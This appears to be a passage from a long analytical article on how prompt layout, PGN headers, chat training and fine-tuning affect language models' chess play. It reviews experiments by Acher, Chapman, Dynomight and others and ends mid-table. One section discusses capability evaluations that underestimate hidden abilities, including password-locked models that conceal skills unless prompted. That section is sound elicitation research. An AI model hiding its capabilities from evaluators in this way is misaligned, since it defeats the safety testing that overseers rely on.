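The problem is clearer in games against an opponent that moved at random, because the model was soon winning and promoting pawns. It played 61 of these games. In 16 of them it gave an illegal reply, and 13 of those replies were promotions that didn't name the new piece. It won 44 of the other 45 games and drew one. Across both sets of games, all 19 promotions cut short in this way were captures. Plain promotions such as h8=Q, which are two characters shorter, don't appear among the errors. A length limit would produce this pattern, but Acher wrote that raising the limit "was not that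 helpful", so it may not be the whole explanation.

Counting these games as forfeits penalizes the model's chess for a formatting error. Acher was unsure how far a harness should go in correcting such errors, because adding the missing queen is easy but the result then partly measures the correction. Acher's program also handled the models inconsistently, completing promotions for GPT-4 but not for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

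### The same header with another model

Text-davinci-003, an older completion model, played badly even with a grandmaster header. It made an illegal reply in 72 of its 73 games and lost the other in 16 moves. The games lasted 12 moves on average. Acher also tried the altered header with this model and saw no particular effect. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of 1750 therefore came mostly from ability already in the model, which the prompt elicited.

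The chat models also did badly, but their prompts were different. They tended to write explanations instead of moves when given the PGN header, so Acher used a system message casting the model as a top grandmaster, followed by one message for each move. GPT-4 made an illegal reply in 30 of 94 games against Stockfish and was rated 1305 with those games counted as losses. Gpt-3.5-turbo failed in 28 of 30 games and lost the other two. Acher considered these results the first solid evidence that chat training makes a GPT model worse at chess. The results fit that explanation, but the models, their training data and the prompt format all differed at once.

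*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* cites Acher for a rating of about 1750 for "GPT 3.5-Turbo", but that rating belongs to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The mix-up is serious because the model named GPT 3.5-Turbo could hardly finish a game in Acher's study.

Acher also tested whether the instruct model depended on familiar openings. In 73 games, the model and Stockfish took over after 10 random moves, and only two games contained an illegal reply. The random moves usually left one player far ahead, so Acher didn't calculate a rating. This result is compatible with Carlini's puzzle results, because a model can track an unfamiliar position well enough to move legally and still choose worse moves.

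### Layout, names and ratings

Discussions of these experiments tend to merge three claims that are supported by quite different evidence: that PGN layout helps, that famous names help, and that high rating tags help.

Most of the evidence on layout is informal. Acher tried more directive prompts early on, beginning with phrases like "You play a chess game", and found them less effective, but didn't say how many games he tested. Collet, in a comment on *a chess game against gpt*, described hundreds of games between a GPT model and Stockfish, mostly at Stockfish's lowest level. Prompts with a PGN move list worked better than prompts with a FEN or with both, but the comment gives no figures for the comparison. The model finished only about one game in 40, so Collet's observations are of a very weak player. They agree with the advice that Slatton received and with the imitation argument, which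 predicts the best play from the most familiar format. None of this evidence compares a bare move list with the same list under a header, so it can't show whether the header helps.

Acher's 99 games are the only engine matches here that test the effect of player names, and they used an altered header rather than removing the names. The altered header still contained "Magnus" and "Ian", the surname of Vasyl Ivanchuk and the initials chess fans use for Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, both grandmasters. It also gave the players grandmaster-level ratings. The result shows that a completion model doesn't need one particular header. Acher's summary that there is "no magic prompt" goes further than this result, because no game used unknown players, weak players or no header.

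The imitation argument would also predict this lack of effect, because both headers suggest strong players. Either header could still help compared with no header or one that names beginners.

High rating tags have been tested somewhat better, though not in engine matches. They made little difference in *ChessGPT*, but that model was much smaller, and the researchers suggested that it had learned one average way of playing for all ratings. Results may also not carry over between models trained on different headers. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) trained on games with the players' names removed, which began with either the result alone or the result and both players' ratings. A model trained with those ratings could learn to connect them with moves, but not what Carlsen's name implies.

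The best later test used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct itself. *UniMaia* compared a Carlsen–Kasparov header with one that had question marks for the names and gave the actual ratings and time control of each game. The score was how often the model's move matched the move the human had played, with the first ten half-moves left out:

| Test games | Carlsen–Kasparov header | Anonymous header with true ratings |
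|---|---|---|
| Lichess blitz | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Lichess, mixed ratings | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| Lichess rapid | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| Over-the-board games | 55.6% | 55.7% |

A one-point gain is small, but it is unlikely to be chance because the rapid set alone has nearly 128,000 positions. The model evidently used the header to some extent. The gain nearly disappeared in over-the-board games. The researchers had added 500 points to those players' ratings to make them comparable to Lichess ratings, so the true ratings were probably closer to those in the grandmaster header.

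Another variant kept the grandmaster header but added a sentence before the moves with the true ratings and time control. It scored 54.9%, 56.4% and 54.6% on the three Lichess sets. This was most of the gain, even though the famous names were still in the header. But the sentence slightly lowered the scores when the opening moves were included.

These figures measure how closely the model matched the human player's moves, not how well it played. When the human player was weak, a closer match includes more of that player's mistakes, so the header with true ratings may have made the model play worse chess. Names, ratings and time control also changed together, and blitz players choose different moves from people with more time.

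A header can still affect a published comparison. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct only with Carlini's header when comparing it with the paper's own model, Allie. In the blitz test reported in *UniMaia*, Allie matched 56.4% of human moves. It led gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by 2.3 points with the grandmaster header and by 1.5 points with the anonymous one, so changing the header cut the lead by more than a third.

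The exact text of Carlini's header is uncertain in later work. *UniMaia* notes that the blog post has Kasparov as White and includes a drawn result, while the published code has Carlsen as White and no Result tag. Acher's experience with "1-0" suggests that this difference matters.

### Newer models and a better test

There seems to be no published header ablation on a general language model from 2025 or 2026. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher used a single four-move sequence to draw both models into an illegal move, but this test did not compare headers. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates frontier models at high reasoning effort from 32 games each against eight engines. That is enough to distinguish a beginner from an expert, but far too few games to detect a header effect of 50 points. Badanin's purpose-built model accepts the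 prompt "You are Magnus Carlsen in his prime", but to imitate particular players closely, Badanin trained 14 separate models on their games instead of relying on a name in the prompt.

A proper ablation would give the same model the same move text under headers that differ in one respect at a time:

- no header
- the usual tags with question marks for names and ratings
- famous names without ratings
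- unknown names with ratings of 2800
- unknown names with ratings of 1200
- famous names with ratings of 1200

The last header separates the effect of names from that of ratings by making them conflict. Every header should have an asterisk in its Result tag, and the output limit should leave room for a capture with promotion and a check sign. Each header should also be tested with the same opponents, temperature and openings, and with an equal number of games as White and Black. Adding a version with the same SAN moves inside an ordinary English request would test the effect of layout as well.

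Comparing headers through engine matches takes many games. Badanin's margin of error is about 30 points after 1,000 games, so the margin for the difference between two headers with 1,000 games each is about 42 points. A test of six headers at that rate would take 6,000 games and could still miss a 30-point effect.

Fixed positions require less testing, because every header can be tried on the same ones and regret can be compared move by move. Jiao and colleagues used this design with the chess network Maia-2, changing only the rating. With a language model, the positions should come from both early and late in games played by weak and strong players, because a header should matter most in the first moves if the imitation argument is right.

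## The same positions under different chat prompts: illegal moves and fine-tuning

In the LessWrong post *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), Theodore Chapman used fixed positions to compare prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that could hardly finish a game in Acher's tests. Chapman wanted to know whether fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a task, can make up for a poor prompt format.

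The positions came from about 6,000 human games on Lichess in which each player had at least 30 minutes, about 500 games that Stockfish 16 played against itself at five levels, and about 300 games that GPT-3.5 models had played. Chapman picked a random point in each game, no earlier than the third turn, and asked the model for the next move. Skipping the first turns made replies in the wrong format much rarer. If every prompt was tried on all 6,800 positions, an illegal-move rate of 5% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Chapman counted illegal moves separately from invalid replies, such as commentary or gibberish, which could not be a move in any position.

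The temperature was 1, so the model picked each token in proportion to its probability. A model that puts 5% of its probability on illegal moves will play one about 5% of the time, even if its most probable move is always legal. At temperature 0, the rates of illegal moves would probably be lower, and the prompts might rank differently.

### The whole game in one message

In the first experiment, a single user message contained the game so far as a SAN list without a header. The system message told the model that it was a chess tutor, that it should suggest a move without commentary, and that the move should be at a 2000 Elo level. Chapman then varied this prompt:

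| Change | Effect on illegal moves |
|---|---|
| Leave out the 2000 Elo sentence | Very little |
| Say that the model is playing White | Very little |
| Say that the model is playing Black | Large |
| End the user message with a reminder of the task | Large improvement |
| Add a line of sample outputs | Large deterioration |

The Elo sentence helped about as little as the rating requests in Badanin's tests. The moves in the record seemed to matter more, since the model did markedly better in games by players rated 1800 or higher than in games by players rated below 1400. This fits the imitation argument and suggests chat training had not removed the effect. But weak players also reach messier positions, and Chapman, unlike Carlini, didn't test the same position with a different history.

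Chapman found it hard to explain why the reminder, "Output your move in algebraic notation without commentary", helped so much. It adds little to the system message except the name of the notation. But it came directly before the reply, and without it the message would have ended with a bare move list.

The sample outputs may have done harm simply because one of them contained an error. The added line gave "Bb3", "O-O" and "aRxd3#" as examples of how to reply, but the last is not correct SAN. A rook from the a-file that captures on d3 with checkmate is written Raxd3#, with the piece first. The model may have copied the error, although Chapman didn't test a corrected version. The line also showed moves without the games they belonged to. Willison (2024) noted that complete examples, each with a game and its answer, greatly improved another chat model.

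Naming a colour in the prompt improved the model's accuracy for that colour. The named colour was the wrong one in half of the positions, and a model that picks a move for White when it is Black's turn will usually suggest an illegal move. The basic prompt already mentioned White, because it asked for "a suggested white opening" if the game had not begun. This might be why naming White changed so little and naming Black changed so much. Most of Chapman's prompts also produced more illegal moves when the model played Black.

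### One message per move

The second experiment presented the game as a conversation with one move per message, as people normally play against a chatbot. Most of these prompts replaced the tutor instruction with a request to play chess against the user.

As a group, the move-by-move prompts led to more illegal moves and worse legal ones. Chapman tried variants that included numbers before White's moves, the closing reminder, or an instruction close to the tutor message. After fine-tuning, none of these changes brought a prompt up to the level of the better group, so the gap is unlikely to come only from the missing numbers or the different instruction.

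Splitting the moves into separate messages may matter for two reasons. Role markers separate the moves in the conversation, whereas a PGN file has only a space or a move number between them. Each move also starts a new message with no space before it, so a tokenizer may encode it differently from the same move in a list. The whole-game prompt keeps the history in its familiar form and changes only the text around it. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

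Another variant put the moves into words, such as "pawn to e4" and "knight to c3", using a scheme Chapman called fairly arbitrary. It also put each move in its own message, so it differed from the whole-game prompts in both notation and layout. Chapman did not try a whole game in words in a single message, which would have tested the effect of words alone.

Among the prompts that almost always produced a move in valid notation, the best led to illegal moves in roughly 5% of positions and the worst in a little more than 25%. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with a PGN header, had an illegal-move rate of about 0.1% as White and 0.25% as Black. If errors were independent, a player with a 5% rate would complete 40 moves without an illegal one in about 13% of games. A player with a 25% rate would do so in about 1 in 100,000 games, and one with a 0.25% rate in about 90% of games.

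In Acher's comparison of chat and completion models, the chat models probably failed partly because of the prompt, which used one message per move, the layout that Chapman found worse. But a better layout would not have closed the gap, since even with Chapman's best chat prompt, the illegal-move rate was at least 20 times that of the completion model.

### Why regret showed less

Regret separated the prompts much less clearly. Chapman couldn't confidently distinguish the mean regret of the best chat prompts from that of the completion model, but this doesn't show that the chat model played equally well. Regret varies a lot from move to move, so the averages were uncertain. More importantly, an illegal move has no regret value, so Chapman compared prompts only on positions where every prompt in the comparison had produced a legal move.

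That rule makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the positions in which the models were most likely to go wrong. It also gives more weight to easy positions, where nearly every prompt leads to a good move. Chapman pointed out that the models had lower mean regret as Black because they made more illegal moves with Black, which removed more of the hard positions.

With a good prompt, a chat model may therefore choose moves about as well as the completion model when it can follow the position, but lose track of the board more often. In a real game, this difference would lead to a large rating gap if illegal moves were forfeits, but allowing retries would hide much of it.

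### Training on each format

Chapman next fine-tuned a copy of gpt-3.5-turbo on each prompt format with a best-of-N method. The model produces N answers to each question, a judge selects the best one, and the model trains on the selected answers. This training should remove the differences between prompts if they come only from the model misunderstanding what the user wants.

After fine-tuning, most of the differences in illegal-move rate between the whole-game prompts disappeared, including the large effects of the reminder and the sample outputs. The move-by-move models also had similar rates to one another, but they made clearly more illegal moves than the whole-game models. Regret showed the same pattern, though less distinctly. No fine-tuned chat model made legal moves as reliably as the completion model did without fine-tuning.

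Chapman also measured how often each pair of models chose the same move in the same position. The five models trained on whole-game prompts agreed with one another most. The models trained on move-by-move prompts agreed with them less often than untrained models given whole-game prompts did. Chapman concluded that training had brought the whole-game models to the same chess-playing behaviour but had failed to activate it in the move-by-move models.

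The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look because the same model can choose different moves when sampled twice at temperature 1. If it gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two independent samples match only 46% of the time. If training sharpens these probabilities to 80%, 15% and 5%, the samples match about 67% of the time. Some of the high agreement could therefore come from the models becoming more confident rather than more alike. The difference in illegal-move rates doesn't depend on how often samples match, so it is better evidence that the gap persisted.

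### The argument about capability evaluations

Chapman's real subject was testing AI models for dangerous abilities. To find the most that a model can do, an evaluator might choose a reasonable prompt, write good sample answers in that format, fine-tune the model on them and measure the result. The evaluator then concludes that probably nobody else could get a substantially better result from the same model for substantially less money.

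That conclusion assumes that another format would have led to about the same result, an assumption Chapman rejected. The argument for it is that the model already has the skill from pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to connect the new format to it. This should be quicker than teaching the model something new, and further gains should then be harder to achieve, so every sensible format should end at about the same level.

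The chess result is a counterexample because an evaluator who had tried only the move-by-move layout would have underestimated the model even after training it. The two layouts contain the same moves, and a person could switch between them by learning to skip a few lines. Chapman inferred that many small groups, each trying a different format, might find one that works much better than the evaluator's, and that a fine-tuned model's score, without a search over formats, is not a reliable upper limit on its ability.

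The study supports this inference for the structure of a prompt but not for its wording. Within the whole-game group, the trained models ended up close together, as the evaluator would assume. Chapman's abstract claims that fine-tuned performance gives "very little information" about what many people trying random formats could achieve, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from one bad layout in one game. The practical difference was also mainly in legality, so an evaluator who looked only at regret would have found a much smaller problem.

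### Objections from the comments

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter named Fabien, who called the work cool but doubted that it showed a general limit on fine-tuning. One objection was that Chapman had trained the models too lightly. OpenAI doesn't give outside users access to a model's weights, and Fabien suspected that its fine-tuning service used a very small LoRA adapter. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

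*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. In Chapman's study, fine-tuning a small adapter through the same service removed most of the differences between whole-game prompts, so the adapter was strong enough to change how the model responded to a prompt. It may still have been too weak for the harder job of adapting to a new layout, and only training all of the weights would settle this.

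Fabien also asked how many training samples Chapman used, how large N was, whether Chapman tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and whether each format had only one training run. The post's main weakness is that it omits these details. Fabien drew on work with password-locked models, which hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. According to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a few high-quality demonstrations are often enough to fully restore the hidden skill. But Fabien warned that the training is far too weak if the learning rate or the number of passes is wrong.

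Luck in single runs can't easily explain Chapman's result. If there were five runs in each group and the format made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the five best were all whole-game models. But settings that suit one layout and not the other could explain it, as could a shortage of samples. Fabien expected an unusual format to need many more samples, but not a huge number. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists the same problem, where a model learns too little from each sample, among the "more boring failures" that could make an evaluation miss a skill.

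Fabien raised another problem with best-of-N training by asking about "gold samples", meaning correct answers from an outside source. If a prompt makes the model less likely to find a good move, the moves selected for training may also be worse. Suppose the best move has a probability of 10% under one prompt and 5% under another. Eight tries would include it 57% of the time under the first prompt and 34% under the second. Chapman wrote that the gap appears "even holding the training data constant", but the post doesn't explain whether this means the same positions or the same target moves. Training models on Stockfish's best moves under both layouts, with steadily larger datasets, would show whether the gap closes.

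Fabien's last objection was that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in one exact notation, so other formats might make it "dumber", much as GPT-4 does worse when it has to write in base64, a code for turning data into letters and digits. This objection limits how far the result carries over to other tasks and models, but it doesn't contradict the result for chess, and it is close to the imitation argument's own explanation of format effects. Format can also have large effects outside chess. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. That paper is about prompting, though, and doesn't address whether fine-tuning removes the effect.

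A second commenter agreed that the original title was overstated, and thought that small changes in any training set-up can alter the result, which has little to do with format. The commenter still found it plausible that serious fine-tuning gets more out of a model than serious prompting. Chapman's data don't contradict that, since the study made no serious effort at either.

### Whether training removes sensitivity to wording

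Later work outside chess gives mixed support to the finding that training makes differently worded prompts converge. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each model trained with one fixed instruction and then took the test under ten paraphrases that it had not seen in training. Choi defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, across the ten:

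| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training, short instruction | After training, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training reduced sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest model, neither training instruction produced a statistically significant change, but their effects differed significantly from each other. Choi used a small LoRA adapter and 10,000 training examples, so light training can remove much of the effect of wording, at least in a model that starts out very sensitive.

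*PAFT* (2025), however, tested a LoRA-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on more than 450 prompts, and typically fewer than 10% of them gave near-optimal performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews evidence that ordinary instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves sensitivity to prompts largely intact. It also cites a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whose best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, so other model families may not be as stable as Choi's larger models.

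In Sadrieh's experiments, on average 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and a phrasing was seldom best or worst on every example. Average scores can hide this. In chess, two prompts could likewise have the same illegal-move rate but fail in different positions, which is a good reason to compare models position by position, as Chapman did. A training method that combines updates from several phrasings nearly halved the variability on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

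None of these studies compares sending the same input as one message with splitting it across several, so they are relevant to Chapman's first experiment but not to the second.

### More training on chess

Chess studies of other format changes suggest that training often recovers only part of the lost performance. In Yusuf's test with missing check signs, fine-tuning on 10,000 games reversed about 83% of the drop in legal moves.

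*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Models that read and wrote SAN improved, while models that used UCI did substantially worse. Giving the position as a FEN, a PGN move list or both made little difference.

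Hwang's team suggests that the models had seen far more SAN than UCI in pretraining. The gap may also partly reflect hints in the prompts, which listed all the legal moves. SAN marks checks with a plus sign and checkmates with a #, but UCI has no such marks. One of their sample prompts includes Qg7#, which shows that the move is checkmate, and the trained model chose it. Their training method also has the same problem as best-of-N training, because a model that rarely finds a good move in UCI gets few good moves to learn from.

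Much heavier training can make nearly all moves legal. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, models trained for 200,000 steps made legal moves nearly 100% of the time from either FEN strings or move lists. But the model trained on move lists found Stockfish's best move only 40% of the time, compared with 58% and just over 60% for the two models trained on FEN. In Chapman's results, by contrast, the formats differed in legality but hardly in regret. The FEN and move-list models in *Causal Masking* differed in training data as well as format, however, and each model was trained only once. Text format also affected whether training worked at all, since the Llama model learned nothing useful until the researchers made it read FEN one character at a time.

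Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on games in a FEN-based format, and it reached an Elo rating of 1788. According to Hwang's team, the training data came to 20 billion tokens, which makes this closer to a second pretraining than to the light tuning in Chapman's study. The result shows that a model can learn to play from a less familiar format if it gets enough data. Whether format still mattered is unknown, because there was no matching training run on move lists.

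Chapman later accepted a similar limit on the original claim, writing that if a dataset could teach the task to an untrained network, its format probably makes almost no difference. The concern applies to small datasets, which depend on what the model already knows. To test this, Chapman trained GPT-4o mini to label 256 tweets as positive or negative, using four different pairs of labels. All four versions also worked on the same task in French. When the instruction asked for the opposite label, only the two natural pairs, "Positive" and "Negative" or 1 and 0, ever produced a model that could follow it. Chapman had also hoped to use the idea to overturn published capability evaluations, but reported failing.

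## Repeating the whole game and giving examples: player reports and matches with chat models

Chapman's better chat prompts put the whole game into one user message. In 2023, people who played ChatGPT for fun had already tried making the model write out the whole game in its own reply before adding a move. Dynomight later tested this trick, called move replay, in matches against Stockfish.

### Prompts that made ChatGPT repeat every move

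In 2023 a good club player posted two games against ChatGPT on a forum. In the first, the model began trying illegal moves on move 19. For the second, the player wrote a stricter prompt. At every turn, the player told ChatGPT to first "repeat all the moves that have already been made", then use Stockfish to find its move, and answer in two labelled lines, with the PGN of the game so far in one and the "Stockfish move" in the other. The second game had no illegal moves, and the player won it on move 28.

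ChatGPT had no connection to Stockfish. If pretending that it did helped, this probably worked the way a grandmaster's name in a game header might. The player thought that naming Stockfish, Kasparov or someone else known to be strong improved the moves of the older ChatGPT and of Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. GPT-4 did not seem to need the pretence, and it correctly answered that it had no access to Stockfish. In a game that ChatGPT won against a very weak computer opponent, the player had also asked for very aggressive chess, hoping that a short, direct game would be easier to track. The player could not tell whether this helped.

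The player reported that the older ChatGPT could get through a reasonable full game with the strict format, but not when they exchanged single moves. The player judged it to be as strong as a weak casual player with a much better opening. These games can't provide an illegal-move rate because, on the rare occasions when the model miscopied the game or suggested an illegal move, the player regenerated the reply or supplied the history again.

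Other players reported similar effects from small changes. In one player's 41-move game against GPT-4, the only invalid reply came after the player typed "Ne4" instead of "12. Ne4", and adding the move number fixed it. A commenter on *A chess game against GPT-4* wrote that ChatGPT-3.5 made legal moves for longer when told to give moves without explanations.

### Six games with and without a special prompt

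*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a prompt in which the user, rather than the model, repeats the game. In the first message, the user tells ChatGPT that it is a grandmaster playing Black and should win as quickly as possible. The user also promises to give the full record of the game before every move and asks for the next move without commentary. Each later message contains the whole record, such as "1. e4 f5 2. Nh3 fxe4 3. Nf4 Nf6" and so on, up to White's latest move. The writer got the prompt from a friend, who had seen it in a comment on the discussion site Hacker News.

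The writer published every game played with ChatGPT-3.5 for the post:

| Opponent | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The writer, with a bizarre opening | special | ChatGPT gave checkmate on move 19 |
| Stockfish level 1 on Lichess | special | ChatGPT gave checkmate on move 22 |
| Stockfish level 2 | special | illegal move on move 33, when far ahead |
| Stockfish level 3 | special | illegal move on move 20, with material even |
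| The writer, with an unusual opening | ordinary conversation | no legal move by move 8 |
| Stockfish level 1 | ordinary conversation | no legal move by move 14 |

A single game can show that a model has a particular ability. The first game left known openings almost at once, so ChatGPT could not have been reciting a memorised game. The final move was checkmate only because of the positions of at least six black pieces. The writer concluded that the model had an internal representation of the board.

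One game is much weaker evidence of how often a model succeeds. A model with an illegal-move rate of 5% would have about a 38% chance of playing 19 moves without an illegal one, so the first game is consistent with that rate. It is evidence against a rate of 25%, at which the chance would be about 0.4%.

The six games together contain slightly more information. With the special prompt, ChatGPT made 92 legal moves and two illegal ones, an error rate of about 2%. Without it, ChatGPT made about 20 legal moves before the two failures, a rate of roughly 9%. Both ordinary conversations broke down earlier than any game with the prompt, but if the prompt made no difference, that ordering would still occur by chance one time in fifteen.

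The writer estimated the model's strength with the prompt at about 1000 Elo, assuming that Stockfish's first three levels were rated 850, 950 and 1050. The writer called these ratings very approximate and noted that sources disagree about them. Another player used a nearly identical prompt for 19 games of 30-minute chess on Chess.com, where ChatGPT reached a rating of 1402 and almost always made legal moves.

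GPT-4's play depended less on the prompt. In an ordinary conversation it checkmated the writer on move 24 but did not recognise that the game was over. With the special prompt it won on move 22 against the writer and on move 25 against Stockfish level 1. Against level 3 it was a few pieces ahead on move 29, when it began writing moves for both players. The writer published only some of the GPT-4 games and tried to choose representative ones.

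Unlike ordinary conversation, the special prompt assigns a role, states a goal, bans commentary and repeats the record of the game. The writer guessed that repeating the record mattered most, because the chess games in the training data probably contained little commentary and were not split between two speakers. Chapman's later tests on thousands of positions support that guess.

### Thirteen models against the weakest Stockfish

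Dynomight's first post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (November 2024), tested 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest setting, according to *Rauno's Shortform*. Every model received the same prompt, which cast it as a chess grandmaster and asked for its next move in standard notation, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played far better than the others, nearly all of which lost badly.

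Acher ended a game at the first illegal reply, but Dynomight's harness kept the games going. Dynomight ran compressed versions of the open models at home and restricted their output to legal moves with a grammar, a set of rules that blocks certain tokens. OpenAI's service did not support full grammars, so the harness asked OpenAI's models up to ten times for a legal move and picked one at random if they gave none.

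Ten tries are enough for nearly any model that can follow the game to produce a legal move. If a model gives an illegal reply 25% of the time and its tries are independent, all ten fail about once in a million positions. If it gives an illegal reply 90% of the time, all ten fail in 35% of positions. Random moves therefore probably had little effect, except on models that already couldn't follow the game.

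The grammar may have hurt the open models more than retries hurt OpenAI's. Suppose a model gives an illegal knight move a probability of 60%, a good bishop move 39% and a useless but legal knight retreat 1%. With retries, the first legal reply is the bishop move 97.5% of the time and the retreat 2.5% of the time. A grammar normally works token by token, so it allows the letter N because one knight move is legal. The model writes that letter 61% of the time, and each time it then has to complete the retreat.

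A Hackaday commenter raised a different concern. If Stockfish had generated the legal moves from best to worst, a model that tended to pick early entries would seem stronger. That could happen if the prompt listed the moves, but a grammar only blocks tokens and does not show the model an ordered list.

The harness can't explain why OpenAI's chat models also did badly, since they had the same ten tries as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Rauno pointed to games run by Karvonen in which GPT-4 lost to the instruct model many times because of illegal moves. Dynomight's retries removed that cause of defeat, and the chat models still lost. Chapman's finding that chat prompts hardly affected regret seems to conflict with this, but Chapman compared only positions in which every prompt had produced a legal move. Dynomight's games also include moves from retries, which may be legal only by chance, and bad, when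 a model has lost track of the board.

Readers on Hacker News criticised both of Dynomight's posts for not reporting how often the models gave illegal replies. With that figure, readers could tell whether the chat models lost because they had lost track of the board or because they tracked it correctly but chose bad moves.

### What could explain the exception

Rauno listed four explanations from the first post. Instruction tuning might destroy a skill that large base models have. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have trained on more chess games. Its architecture might be different, or chess might have to compete with other kinds of training data. Other model families had no comparable gap between base and chat versions, which counts against tuning as a complete explanation, because tuning can't remove a skill that the base model never had.

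A reader of Rauno's note objected that the base models were given an instruction, although experimenters usually have such models continue a text. The objection is reasonable, so the test probably understated the open base models' ability. Hackaday suggested that instruct models do better because they are extensively tuned on instructions, but the chat models also had that kind of training and lost.

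Many readers suspected that OpenAI's model secretly called a chess engine when it recognised chess notation. But in Carlini's puzzles the model played worse after a strange move history, which would not affect an engine that received only the current position. On Hacker News, derefr suggested that the model instead passes the game to a second language model, or switches on a small set of added weights, trained mostly on chess. This is harder to rule out, because such a model could still respond to changes in the prompt. There is no evidence for it, and the PGN games that OpenAI described in GPT-4's training data can explain the model's skill without it.

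Soon after the first post, Dynomight added that nobody had yet found the correct explanation.

### Three examples and the whole game repeated

In the second post, published a week after the first, Dynomight argued that completion models naturally continue a game with a good move and that recasting the task as a chat makes the result much worse. The evidence was a series of prompts for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models. According to Willison, two changes helped most, and with them GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct:

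- three worked examples, each with a game as input and the expected output
- an instruction to repeat the entire sequence of moves before giving the next one, which Dynomight called regurgitation

This result is evidence against the idea that chat training destroys the skill. GPT-4o's weights were the same with every prompt, so the better play came from an ability it already had. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o had more chess skill than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, or that chat training had done no damage.

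Dynomight's examples contained valid moves and the games that led to them, unlike the bare sample outputs that made illegal moves more common in Chapman's test. They showed the model what to do with a move list as well as how to write the reply. Three games can hardly teach a model chess, so the examples must mostly have helped it use what it learned in pretraining.

Dynomight also found that listing the legal moves in the prompt made play worse, which is surprising because the list rules out illegal moves. However, the list puts thirty or so candidate moves, most of them bad, between the game and the reply, and ordinary PGN files have no such list. The model may then be choosing from the list instead of continuing the game. The finding is specific to the prompts and models that Dynomight tried, and later experimenters, including Lesort's team, routinely supplied legal moves.

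Fine-tuning was a smaller part of the second post, and Willison found the prompting results more convincing. In the comments on Dynomight's first post, one reader cited a tweet from an OpenAI employee, which a reply took to mean that fine-tuning on 100 examples had brought GPT-3.5 in chat mode up to the instruct model's level. That would beat any of Chapman's fine-tuned chat models on legality. The two claims may concern different measures or different versions of the model, and the tweet is weak evidence.

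### How move replay works

Suppose the game has gone 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 and a chat model has to answer for Black. Without replay, its reply starts immediately after a role marker, and the first thing it writes is the move, perhaps "a6". With replay, the process is longer:

1. The instruction or the examples lead the model to begin its reply with "1. e4".
2. The model copies the rest of the record from the conversation, one token at a time. If each message contained only one move, it also joins the moves into a single list and restores the numbers.
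3. After "3. Bb5", the text just before the next token looks like part of a PGN file. The instruction and the role markers are still in the input, but further back.
4. The most natural continuation is now Black's third move, and the model writes " a6".
5. The harness reads only the last move and checks it against the real board.

The fourth step also avoids a tokenization problem. A chat reply that opens with the move lacks the space that comes before Black's move in a game record.

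With replay, a model that plays Black for 40 moves writes 1,640 moves instead of 40, and 1,600 of those are copies. Even with 99.9% accuracy per copied move and independent errors, the chance of copying all 1,600 correctly would be only about 20%. A single error can make the model answer a different position. A harness that stores the true record can detect the error and ask again, as the club player did by hand in 2023.

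Repeating the whole game may also repeat evidence of weak play. If ChatGPT has blundered twice, for example, both blunders appear in the text again just before its next move. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which describes chess language models trained on different players' games, cites work in which weak or implausible moves in the history led models to predict worse continuations.

### Familiar text or room to compute

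The account above attributes the gain to familiar text, but replay also gives the model more tokens over which to compute before it outputs a move, which could explain the gain instead. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* considers both explanations and suggests that the network might store a representation of the board at each move in the record. Repeated moves would then act somewhat like filler tokens, which add no new information but give the network more places to store and process information.

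A second copy of the game could help because a transformer processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. When the model first reads White's third move, it has no access to the thirtieth. When it processes the third move again in the copy, the whole game is available, and it can take into account that the piece was later captured. But an exact copy adds no intermediate results, such as "the knight is now on d5", that the model could use in its next step. Replay therefore offers less room for step-by-step calculation than ordinary written reasoning of the same length.

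The model's probabilities for the next move depend on the tokens before it, so they would also be the same whether the model copied the game record without error or the harness inserted the correct record at the start of the reply. Comparing the two methods could measure copying mistakes but could not separate the two explanations.

A better test would use the same positions and change what stands between the question and the new move:

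| Text before the new move | If familiar text matters | If room to compute matters |
|---|---|---|
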